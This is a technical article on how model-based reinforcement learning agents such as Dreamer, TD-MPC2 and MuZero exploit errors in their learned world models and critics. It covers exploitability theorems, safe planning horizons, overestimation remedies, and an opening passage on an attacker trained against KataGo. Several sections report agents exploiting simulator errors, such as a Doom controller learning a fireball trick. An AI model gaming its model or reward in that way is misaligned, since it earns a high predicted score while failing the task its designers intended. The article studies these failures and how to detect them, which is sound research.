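The main theorem covers any policy set that contains an open subset. Roughly, such a set contains some policy and all the policies that result from slightly changing its action probabilities, separately in each state. On such a set, two transition models are always exploitable unless they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The Doom simulator at a temperature of 0.10 was nearly trivial, since almost every controller survived.

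A small example shows why reversals are hard to avoid. Suppose the delivery robot can adjust how often it takes the corridor and how often it slows down on wet floors. In its world model, taking the corridor one percentage point more often adds 10 to the policy's value, and slowing down one point more often adds 1. The true figures are 10 and 2, so the model's figure is correct for the corridor but too low for slowing down. If the robot takes the corridor one point more often and slows down seven points less often, the policy's value rises by 3 in the model (10 − 7) but falls by 4 in reality (10 − 14).

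The same construction works whenever the two sets of figures are not proportional. Each set is a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise its value fastest. If the two models' gradients point in different directions at any policy in the open subset, some small change to that policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, which produces a reversed pair.

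The only exception is when the gradients point in the same direction throughout the subset. The proof shows that the models are then equivalent on the whole policy set. It uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. If two such functions have proportional gradients in one small region, their gradients are proportional everywhere.

The theorem still holds if an engineer considers only the set of all policies within a small margin of the best one, or only the set of policies that almost always take the same action in a given state.

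Skalse and colleagues proved the matching theorem for rewards in 2022. Their proof relied on a policy's value being linear in the reward, but value is not linear in the transition probabilities. The 2026 argument compares two value functions directly, whether they differ in their transitions or their rewards, so the earlier theorem follows as a special case.

### Choosing from a finite list of policies

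Skalse and colleagues also had a positive result for agents that can choose only from a finite list of policies. For any true reward, there is a nontrivial proxy that ranks the policies differently but cannot be hacked. You can find one by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The two policies must tie before they swap places, and at that point the proxy no longer distinguishes between them but has not reversed any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing technical condition, which rules out lists where all the policies would tie at once.

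This guarantee does not carry over to world models. The counterexample has two states, A and B, and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1 in state A, the second earns 1 in state B, and everything else earns nothing. The agent is equally likely to start in either state. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third always takes the first action. Under any transition model, the first policy gets the maximum return, the second gets nothing and the third falls in between. Every transition model therefore gives the same ranking, so no safe model gives a different one.

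The failure is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody could exploit a world model in this example. Even a very wrong model would rank the three policies correctly. But there is no general guarantee for finite lists of policies, and the paper leaves open which conditions would provide one.

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and ignores a reversal unless the gap between the two policies exceeds $\varepsilon$ both in the model and in reality. Let $\delta$ be the model error, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event after the same state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed the tolerance as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is no longer than the safe horizon

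$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\right).$$

The formula comes from a bound on how much the value of a single policy can differ between the two models. With $h$ for the effective horizon, that difference is at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ on both sides requires the errors in two policy values to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error must exceed $\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

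With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the safe horizon is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps. In an example of the worst case, a robot earns 1 point per step while it stays on a ramp. The left lane is safe, but in the right lane the robot has a 1 per cent chance per step of falling off and earning nothing more. The world model swaps the two lanes, so the robot chooses the riskier one. At an effective horizon of 11, the left lane is worth 11 points and the right lane 10, so the robot loses 1 point.

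Dreamer 3's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. On the same ramp, the safe lane would be worth 333 points and the other lane about 77. Keeping every reversal within a tolerance of 1 would require a model error of about 0.000009. Dreamer 3's short imagined rollouts do not shorten this horizon, because its critic also learns mostly from the world model.

The highest possible return at such a horizon is 333, so a tolerance of 1 is strict. It allows reversals of only 0.3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 9 per cent at a horizon of 11. If the engineer accepts 9 per cent in both cases, the permitted error at the longer horizon rises to about 0.0003.

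The bound also describes the worst case, and only for problems with finitely many states and actions. In two small examples with a discount factor of 0.9, the largest actual reversal was 0.66 with the less accurate model, where the bound allowed 8.79, and 4.35 with the more accurate one, where the bound allowed 8.52. Dreamer 3 succeeds on a wide range of tasks, very probably with model errors far above 0.000009, so the worst case seems a poor guide to typical performance.

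### The right goal in the wrong world

The Doom experiment shows that checking an agent's reward predictor may not be enough to make the agent safe. The agent's goal was to stay alive, as the researchers intended, and the fault was in the recurrent network's predictions about fireballs. The theorem supports the same conclusion, since it assumes that the reward is correct and is the same in the model as in reality.

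*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for every reversed pair of policies, some wrong reward function would produce the same reversal in an agent with a perfect world model. So an observer who saw only that the robot preferred the worse policy could not tell whether its goal or its world model was wrong. Separate components help because an engineer can test the world model and the reward predictor one at a time.

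*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows how a wrong world model can affect a planner with a perfect goal. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square on an 8 × 8 grid. Twelve numbers describe its situation, but only six affect the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key. The others, such as a colour, have no effect. The planner searches four steps ahead, applies the true reward to the predicted states and uses the exact optimal value for later steps.

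The researchers added noise to the world model's predictions. When the noise affected only the irrelevant numbers, the agent succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes, the same as with a perfect model. When most of the noise fell on the relevant numbers, it succeeded in 37 per cent, although the two models' total prediction error differed by only 1 per cent. Errors in relevant numbers did more harm the deeper the planner searched. The safe-horizon formula ignores relevance, so it gives a wrong prediction about a meaningless colour the same weight as one about the key.

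The goal determines which of a world model's errors matter. In a second task, the colour determined which of two squares was the target and which was a hazard. A world model that predicted the colour badly still gave 97 per cent success on the first task, but only 82 per cent on the second. This complicates correcting an agent by replacing its reward predictor and keeping its world model. The new goal may depend on predictions that were already wrong but did not matter for the old one, so the engineer would need to retest the world model for the new goal.

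Relevant error is not a reliable measure of a world model's quality either. Wang and colleagues trained seven models from data, and the planner succeeded in only 4 per cent of episodes when using the one with the lowest relevant error. Another model was trained on purely random play, in which the agent rarely picked up the key, and it did not learn that the agent would then be carrying it. The planner never succeeded with this model, even though the model's average error was no higher than that of models that worked well. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator was also trained on random play, but this suited their task because the monsters attack no matter what the player does.

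### Will a learning agent find the exploit?

The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but the agent might never encounter it in training. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs in which the neglected policy is excellent but too complicated for the agent to discover. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating that policy before release.

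The theorem may not apply to a particular network. A network with fewer weights than the environment has states cannot adjust its action probabilities separately in every state, so the policies it can represent contain no open subset. Such a network can still learn to exploit its simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had only 1,088 weights, far fewer than the number of situations in Doom, yet it learned the trick with the fireballs.

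People who train robots in learned simulators treat exploitation as a practical problem. *WoVR* (2026), which presents one such training method, criticises earlier methods for using the world model as a drop-in simulator without dealing with errors that a policy can exploit.

Current robot world models make errors that a policy could learn to exploit. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations (for instance, by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early) and ran them in a physics simulator to see which ones failed. They then used a world model with a built-in value prediction to score 484 failed attempts. It gave about 80 per cent of them a value above 0.5, which the researchers counted as predicting success. After they fine-tuned the model on examples of altered actions, the share fell to between 30 and 43 per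 cent across four training runs. In one of these runs, the share of successful attempts that the model marked as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent, so part of the improvement may come from the model predicting failure more often in general. No policy had trained against these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would learn to exploit the errors.

Researchers may be able to find such openings in advance. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter world model, largely following Dreamer 4's design, on recordings of 200 tasks. The model's false predictions were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data. In the video game Pong, for example, the ball could jump back into play after a point. One warning sign is disagreement between predictions, which the researchers measure by running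 the same prediction several times with different random noise and checking how much the results differ.

Hansen and Wang also used their warning signs to decide where to collect new data, and adapted the model to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 real trajectories. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed a similar idea in 2018, which was to reward an agent for visiting places where its world model predicts badly. Both ideas require access to the real environment, which Dreamer 4 does not use. The warning signs passed a test against actual prediction errors on 9,000 held-out sequences, but none of those sequences came from a policy trained to find the model's mistakes. Such a policy would be a harder test because it could settle on errors that the model makes consistently, in which case repeated predictions would agree with one another and still be wrong.

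## TD-MPC2: a planner that overrates its own plans

In the Doom experiment, the fault lay in the learned simulator. A planner can also go wrong with an accurate world model, because it relies on the critic to score the final state of each imagined plan. TD-MPC2, an agent that controls simulated robots, is a well-studied example. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested it on 104 tasks with the same settings and trained one large version to perform 80 tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. On tasks with many joints, however, its critic can estimate returns many times higher than those its policy network earns.

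### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

Unlike Dreamer, TD-MPC2 uses its reward head and critics every time it acts. It also has an encoder, a dynamics network that predicts the next latent state, and a policy network. It has no decoder, so an engineer cannot turn its imagined states into pictures. Each of its five critics produces an estimate, $\hat Q(z,a)$, of the return from taking action $a$ in latent state $z$ and following the policy network afterwards. The planner averages these estimates.

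The agent plans three steps ahead, using a method called MPPI (model predictive path integral control):

1. The planner draws 512 sequences of actions. The policy network proposes 24 of them, and the rest come from bell curves, one for each component of the action at each step.
2. The dynamics network predicts the latent states that each sequence would lead to.
3. The planner scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and the critic's estimate for the final state.
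4. It keeps the 64 best sequences and refits the bell curves to them, giving more weight to higher scores.
5. After six rounds, the agent draws its action from the curves for the first step, carries it out and plans again.

The score of a sequence is

$$\hat r(z_0,a_0) + \gamma\, \hat r(z_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, \hat r(z_2,a_2) + \gamma^3\, \hat Q(z_3,a_3),$$

where the dynamics network supplies each next state, $z_{k+1} = d(z_k,a_k)$. The planner searches for the bell curves whose sequences have the highest expected score. In the published code, the policy network chooses the last action, $a_3$, as Evers (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis, points out.

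With the usual discount factor of 0.99, most of the score comes from the critic. If an agent earned the same reward at every step for ever, the critic's estimate would make up about 97 per cent of the score, and the three predicted rewards would make up the rest.

An engineer who edited only the reward head would therefore change very little. Further training would not pass her edit to the critic, because TD-MPC2 trains its critic on the rewards stored in the replay buffer, whereas Dreamer's critic learns mostly from predicted rewards. She would have to relabel the stored rewards and retrain the critic, or edit the critic directly. Her correction would then affect the agent's next decision, although the policy network would still propose some of the action sequences. These points follow from the training equations, not from an experiment.

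### Why the winning plan tends to be overrated

Suppose that two plans are each worth 10, and that the critic's error for each is +2 or −2 with equal probability, independently of the other. The errors average zero, so the critic is unbiased about any one plan. But the planner picks the higher estimate, which is 12 unless both errors are negative. The winning estimate therefore averages

$$\tfrac34 \times 12 + \tfrac14 \times 8 = 11,$$

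which is 1 too high. With ten such plans, the winning estimate is 12 in all but one case in 1,024.

Overrating harms the planner's choices only when the errors differ between plans. A critic that added 50 to every estimate would leave those choices unchanged. But suppose one plan is worth 10 and another 9, and the critic's error on each is independently +2 or −2 with equal probability. A quarter of the time, the critic scores the better plan at 8 and the worse one at 11, so the planner picks the worse one.

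A similar bias enters the critic's training. The policy network learns to pick actions with high estimates, and the critic's training target includes its own estimate for the action that the policy would take next:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(\hat Q_i(z',a'),\, \hat Q_j(z',a')\big), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z')$$

Taking the lower estimate from two randomly chosen critics, $i$ and $j$, is meant to offset the bias. If the critics' errors are independent, this lowers the average winning estimate in the example from 11 to 9.75, but with ten plans the average is still about 11.8. Critics trained on the same data may also share errors, which would make the minimum less effective.

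### The planner gathers the data, but the critic evaluates the policy

An agent that is still learning should correct an overrated plan after trying it, but Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TD-M(PC)²* that TD-MPC2's design hinders this correction. The planner chooses the actions that fill the replay buffer, while the critic learns to estimate the policy network's return. The critic's training target therefore requires an estimate for the policy's next action, which the planner may never choose. If that estimate is too high, the buffer may contain no outcome that contradicts it. Lin and colleagues call this problem policy mismatch.

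They illustrate it with a small graph of six states, and the delivery robot can show the same effect. Suppose the critic correctly estimates the lift at 10 but estimates the courtyard gate at 13, when it is worth only 8. The robot plans one step ahead, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From the loading bay, it can earn 6 points on the way to the lift by dropping off a second parcel, while going to the gate costs 1 point. The lift therefore scores $6 + 9 = 15$ and the gate $-1 + 11.7 = 10.7$, so the robot always takes the lift and never corrects its estimate of the gate. Then one day it starts from the mail room, where either route costs 1 point. The lift now scores 8 and the gate still scores 10.7, so the robot goes to the gate, although that route's true score is 6.2. An agent that just moved to the place with the highest estimate would have gone to the gate on its first day and corrected the error.

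The robot corrects the error too once it has been to the gate, so the example shows only a delay. Lin and colleagues argue that in TD-MPC2 the errors build up over training and push the planner and the policy further apart. Their theorems give weak support for this, so the case rests on the experiments. One theorem puts an upper bound on the performance gap between planner and policy. With TD-MPC2's settings, the bound allows the gap to grow about 66-fold in each round of training, but a bound this loose is not evidence that the gap will grow. Under another theorem, a performance gap implies a difference between the two policies' action probabilities, but even the largest possible gap guarantees a difference of only half a percentage point.

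### How large the overestimation is

Lin and colleagues ran the policy network without the planner for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted return with the critic's estimate at the start of an episode. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Components in each action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
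| Humanoid with hands, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

In the running task, the estimate was nearly 23 times the policy's actual return. The error was much larger in tasks with many action components, where the policy has more unfamiliar actions to drift towards.

These percentages compare the critic's estimates with the returns of the policy network acting alone, so they do not measure how far the planner's own plans fell short. The planner usually performs better than the policy. If the policy's return is 5, the planner's is 10 and the critic estimates 9, the estimate is 80 per cent too high for the policy, which the critic is meant to evaluate, but still below the planner's return. A very weak policy also inflates the percentage, because the same error is divided by a smaller return. Lin and colleagues measured the error at the start of episodes,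 where they expected it to be largest.

Even so, the same critic scores the end of every plan, and its error did not shrink towards zero with training. Lin and colleagues report that the humanoid made exaggerated movements, which they link to overestimated values.

TD-MPC2 can perform well despite a poor critic because planning makes it less sensitive to the critic's errors. In the worst-case bounds, a three-step planner loses about a third as much return to an error of a given size as an agent that looks only one step ahead. In the running task, the critic's error grew almost steadily over two million training steps with one-step planning. With three-step planning, the error grew faster at first but its growth then slowed, and the agent earned more reward.

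### Training the policy to stay near the planner

The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose takes fewer than ten lines of code. The agent stores the planner's bell curves along with each action, and the policy network learns by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(z,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid z) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid z)\big].$$

The first term favours actions that the critic scores highly, and the second keeps the policy varied. The third term, which is new, rewards the policy for choosing actions that were likely under $\mu$, the planner's stored distribution. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the cloned policy has a similar purpose, but it keeps the policy close to human players. Lin and colleagues left the planner itself unconstrained because they wanted it to keep exploring.

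They tested the change on 21 tasks that involve controlling bodies with many joints. On the humanoid locomotion tasks from HumanoidBench, the average return at the end of training was more than twice that of TD-MPC2. On seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, an older and easier benchmark, it was only slightly higher. The critic's estimates also moved much closer to the actual returns on all four tasks in the table above.

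In another test on two tasks, a policy that only imitated the planner and did not use the critic did almost as well. This fits the diagnosis, since an imitating policy rarely requires the critic to evaluate unfamiliar actions. However, a better policy also gives the planner better proposals, so more accurate estimates may not explain all of the improvement.

BMPC (Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control), a 2025 successor to TD-MPC2, relies on imitation throughout. According to Evers, its policy network learns to copy the planner's stored distributions. Those distributions go out of date as the networks improve, so BMPC regularly reruns the planner on old states to refresh them, a step called reanalysis. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses BMPC as a base for some experiments because its policy is better than that of TD-MPC2, whose policy performs far worse than its own planner.

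Evers points out that reanalysis brings back part of the mismatch. The agent never executes the refreshed plans, so they remain untested, but the policy still learns to copy them. The critic's training targets then depend on the world model's predictions for those untested actions.

BMPC computes its critic's training targets from predicted rewards, which should make it easier to correct than TD-MPC2. An engineer could edit the reward head and freeze it, and further training would then fit the critic to the new rewards.

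### Penalising disagreement and averaging estimates

Another approach is to change what the planner maximises. Spieler and Behnke subtract a penalty when the five critics disagree. For each state along the plan they compute

$$u = \text{mean}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_5) \times \text{std}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_5)$$

and take $0.01\,u$ off the score. Recall the January robot from the first example, which preferred the courtyard by 5.06 to 4.58 because its critic overrated the locked gate. If five critics gave the gate an average of 13 with a standard deviation of 4, the penalty there would be 0.52. The courtyard's score would fall to 4.54, and the robot would take the corridor, provided the critics agreed about the other states. If all five critics said 13, there would be no penalty and the robot would still go to the gate.

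The formula includes the mean to adapt the penalty to tasks with different reward scales. But in tasks with mostly negative rewards, the average estimate can be below zero. This makes $u$ negative, so subtracting it raises the score of plans that the critics disagree about.

Dream-MPC also searches far less. It takes five action sequences from the policy network and improves each with one step of gradient ascent, which uses the networks' derivatives to find small changes that raise the score. It evaluates the world model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for TD-MPC2's planner. Comparing fewer plans makes it less likely that the planner will choose one because its score is too high by chance, although gradient ascent can also move a plan directly towards actions that are scored too highly. Spieler and Behnke tested the method on 24 tasks and report that it can outperform the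 sampling planner, with the best overall results when it starts from BMPC's policy.

EfficientTDMPC, which Evers built on BMPC, averages more estimates before the planner compares plans. It uses several dynamics networks instead of one, and scores each plan as if it ended after one step, after two steps, and so on. In the courtyard example, if the critic overrated the gate but was right about the two states before it, the one-step and two-step estimates would both be 1.41 and the three-step estimate would be 5.06. Their average would be 2.63, so the robot would choose the corridor. Averaging would help less if the error had already spread to the earlier states through the critic's training targets.

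Evers also penalises plans whose estimates disagree, but only during reanalysis. This makes sense because an overrated plan gets tested when the agent carries it out, whereas reanalysis trains the policy on the plan without that test.

EfficientTDMPC learned faster than BMPC across 35 tasks, with three training runs each. Evers reports the best results to date on the harder tasks of both benchmarks and results equal to the best on the easier ones. The penalty produced statistically significant gains, but the two kinds of averaging did not on their own. Training the networks more often per step of experience also produced significant gains, though it is not a remedy for overestimation. In a test on three tasks, a moderate penalty improved the performance of a walking humanoid, but larger penalties worsened that of a running dog.

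### Scoring the chosen plan a second time

*Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) adds a planner to a Dreamer-type agent, but only during training. The planner searches for a good eight-step plan, and the agent then decides whether to follow the plan or its actor. Once trained, the agent uses only its actor.

The world model is random, so the same plan can score differently each time it is imagined. A plan may win the search partly because its imagined runs happened to score well. Tran and Yu therefore have the agent discard the search scores and imagine both the winning plan and the actor's own sequence of actions four more times each. The agent follows the plan only if its average score beats the actor's by more than twice the standard deviation of the actor's four scores.

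This removes the bias that comes from lucky runs. In the example with two plans worth 10, if the errors of ±2 came from chance in the imagined runs, the winning plan's new score would average 10 instead of 11. It does not remove errors that the world model or critic makes every time, such as a critic always giving the locked gate 13.

On three robot tasks that require precise handling, agents trained with this check succeeded in 53 per cent of episodes. Agents that followed every plan succeeded in 32 per cent, and the base agent without planning in 8 per cent. The check greatly increased success on two tasks and slightly reduced it on the third.

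Tran and Yu also tested individual plans by running the planner's choice and the actor's choice from the same restored simulator state. The predicted advantage was positive for 91 per cent of the plans, but only 33 per cent led to a higher return. The others were not necessarily all harmful, since some may have tied with the actor. Larger predicted advantages were more reliable, but even among the tenth of plans with the largest predicted advantages relative to the variation in the actor's scores, only 42 per cent beat the actor.

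In a longer test, the agents continued for 50 steps from 1,800 restored states. The actor alone failed in 1,054 of these and succeeded in 746. Following every plan turned 25 of the failures into successes and 31 of the successes into failures. With the check, those numbers were 44 and 13.

### A study in which every planner was equally optimistic

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) found little sign that a more powerful search widens the gap between predicted and received return. A wider gap might be expected if planners exploit errors in their estimates. In two navigation tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, using networks trained only on recorded data. Younger compared two sampling planners, MPPI and a similar method called CEM, with a planner that uses gradients to improve a plan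 step by step.

For each plan that the robot carried out, Younger subtracted the discounted return it received from the predicted return. On average, every planner overestimated its return, by 2.05 to 2.19 with plans of 10 steps, 2.20 to 2.44 with 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. When the gradient-based planner started from a plan found by MPPI, its overestimate was not significantly different from those of the sampling planners, and Younger found no evidence that it exploits the model more than they do. Without that starting plan, it had the largest overestimate at 20 and 30 steps.

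A gap of 2 is large for this robot, since at 20 steps the gradient-based planner with the sampled start earned an average of only 2.34 over a whole episode. But much of the gap may come from how Younger trained the critic. The training penalises underestimates more than twice as heavily as overestimates so that the critic learns the value of the best actions in the data, and this is expected to make its estimates optimistic. Every planner in the comparison maximises the same kind of score, so the equal gaps do not show how much of the optimism comes from choosing the highest-scoring plan. A policy that acted without planning would have been a useful comparison.

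These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues. The robot's actions had only two components, and TD-MPC2's overestimation was small on the task with four-component actions. Younger's critic also learned only from actions in the data, which avoids the mismatch that Lin and colleagues describe. The evidence is limited to two tasks, with one trained model for each setting. Each planning length used its own world model, so the rise in optimism with longer plans could come from differences between the models rather than from plan length.

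### What the gap reveals about an agent's goal

None of these experiments shows an agent pursuing a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The humanoid may make exaggerated movements because it wrongly predicts that they will earn the running reward, not because it has a strange goal. An engineer can test this explanation by comparing the return the explicit critic predicts with the return the robot receives. If the agent were only a policy network, she would see the same movements but have no predicted return to check.

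A critic's accurate predictions do not show that the reward is the right one. If the designers had accidentally rewarded the humanoid for flailing, an accurate critic would predict a high return for flailing.

TD-MPC2's critic estimates the return of the policy network, so the engineer can miss an overestimate if she compares the critic's predictions with the planner's higher return. She should instead test the critic by letting the policy act alone, as Lin and colleagues did. A paired trial like that of Tran and Yu is more informative about the planner's decisions, but it requires a simulator that she can reset to an earlier state.

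Measuring the gap takes time, because the critic predicts rewards far into the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, she must watch for about 300 steps before the remaining rewards account for less than 5 per cent of the total weight. With Dreamer 3's factor of 0.997, it takes about 1,000 steps. She also learns only about behaviour that the agent has tried. The robot always leaves the loading bay by the lift, so she measures no gap, even though its critic still overrates the gate.

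## MuZero and KataGo: search guided by a value network with blind spots

TD-MPC2 scores 512 action sequences in parallel. Programs that play board games usually search a tree instead, in which many sequences share their opening moves and the program chooses which branches to extend during the search. MuZero and KataGo both search this way and rely on a critic, which the literature on games calls a value network. MuZero learns its world model, while KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses the game's actual rules. KataGo's simulated moves therefore always lead to the same positions as in a real game, and only its networks can be wrong.

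### How tree search uses the critic

The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, the program starts from the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. The critic estimates the value of that position, and the program includes the estimate in the average for every move on the path that led there. On the way down, it picks the move with the highest

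$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value found so far below move $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability the policy network gives the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term favours moves the policy network recommends but the search has rarely tried. After a fixed number of simulations (800 for MuZero in board games, 50 in Atari games), the agent picks a move, usually one the search has tried often.

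An isolated error in the critic does little harm. If the critic overrates one in a hundred of the positions searched after a move by 0.5, the move's average rises by only 0.005. The search will tend to return to the overrated position and expand the positions that follow it. If the critic scores those correctly, the average comes back down. If it overrates them too, extra simulations add more wrong estimates to the average instead of correcting it.

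The policy network can also keep the search away from an error. Suppose it gives one move a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent. Values run from 0 to 1, and an untried move counts as 0. If the first move's average value stays at 0.5, the search won't try the second until it has run about 1,600 simulations, twice as many as MuZero runs per move in board games. If the two probabilities were equal, it would try the second move on the third simulation.

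### A world model that only has to get the value right

Dreamer's world model learns partly by reconstructing images. MuZero's has no such task. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe it, one network encodes the observation as a latent state. A second takes a latent state and an action, and outputs the next latent state and a predicted reward. A third outputs the policy and the value. Training runs a recorded sequence of actions through the model for $K = 5$ steps and minimises

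$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big]$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The three terms compare the predicted reward $r^k$ with the reward received, the value $v^k$ with a return computed from the recorded game, and the policy $p^k$ with the move probabilities that the search produced. No term compares the latent state with the world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point: the transition model has no explicit target of its own.

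This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and to set a new record across 57 Atari games.

The theory behind such models is called value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the one-step update that a model gives for a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that scores states:

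$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets, even if they differ in every other way.

Suppose the delivery robot leaves a junction and ends up at the lift, worth 10, or at the courtyard gate, worth 8, with equal probability. The average is 9. A model that always predicts the mail room, worth 9, gives the same update, although it is wrong about the robot's location every time. If an engineer then changes the goal so that the lift is worth 2, the true average falls to 5. The model still gives 9 because it never predicts the lift.

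So a value-equivalent model has the goal built into it. In *Not All Errors Matter*, the researchers added noise that caused errors, which became harmful under a new goal. MuZero's training objective permits such errors even without added noise.

Adding policies and functions to the two sets leaves less room for such errors. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 360 free numbers. If the model must produce the right updates for four suitably different policies and five independent functions, up to 200 of those numbers can remain undetermined, according to a bound proved by Grimm and colleagues. With ten independent functions, only the true model remains.

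In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues study a looser requirement, under which the model only has to give each policy in the set its correct value function. They show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on how far the model falls short of this requirement. If the model meets the requirement for every deterministic policy, planning in it produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment, even though the model may be wrong about anything that doesn't affect value. The guarantee fails if even one policy is missing, because that policy could be the only optimal one.

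### Looking inside MuZero's latent states

An engineer can still add a decoder. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder on two board games and three Atari games and found that the decoder made little overall difference to performance. In Go, the decoded boards showed the stones accurately in familiar positions, but some false, blurry stones appeared in positions that came up early in training but no longer did by the end. Accuracy fell as the model predicted further ahead, and it fell more in the Atari games, especially beyond the five steps used in training.

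The latent state may contain information that is missing from the decoded image. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the decoded image often had no ball. The agent still averaged about 359 points, which would be hard without tracking the ball, so the latent state probably contained the ball's position in a form that the decoder failed to recover.

A decoder fitted to real observations may also fail on imagined states. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted the latent states that MuZero encoded from a real episode alongside those it predicted for the same actions, and found the two sets in completely different regions of the latent space. Training the decoder on imagined states as well, as Guei and colleagues did, reduces this problem. It may also help the agent. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that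 a reconstruction loss made MuZero's model more faithful without fundamentally changing what planning contributes.

### How well MuZero's model judges unfamiliar plans

MuZero learns only from policies that it has actually followed. He, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, tested how accurate its model is for other policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so each action sequence had a single correct total. The researchers measured the error as

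$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|,$$

the gap between the rewards that a sequence of $h$ actions really earns and those that the model predicts for it. The critic plays no part in this measure.

The error for the agent's own behaviour was close to zero over short sequences and grew with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to take it. The error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that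 came later. Searching deeper in a model will not find a better policy if the model does not give that policy a higher score.

The full MuZero agent performed much better when it planned than when it used its policy network alone, but some of that gain could have come from the critic. To isolate the world model's effect, He and colleagues replaced the critic's estimates with the rewards from random actions inside the model, and compared the result with the same search in the true environment. They ran each search with and without guidance from the policy network.

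Without guidance, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than search in the true environment, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the true environment did. In Breakout it did not beat the policy network. Search relied on random actions in both the learned model and the true environment, so those actions don't explain why it did worse in the learned model.

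In a further test on Cart Pole, guided search visited sequences that the model predicted more accurately. He et al. conclude that the policy network both saves time and keeps the search where the model is reliable. This makes it harder to correct an agent's goal, because a new goal usually calls for behaviour that the old agent avoided, and the model is least accurate about that behaviour.

### An attacker trained against KataGo

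In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. KataGo's network has a policy head and a value head, and the value head estimates the probability of winning. KataGo learns from games against itself. Its reward is whether it wins under the rules, and its search applies those rules exactly. If KataGo badly misjudges a position, the cause is therefore not a mistaken reward or an inaccurate simulator.

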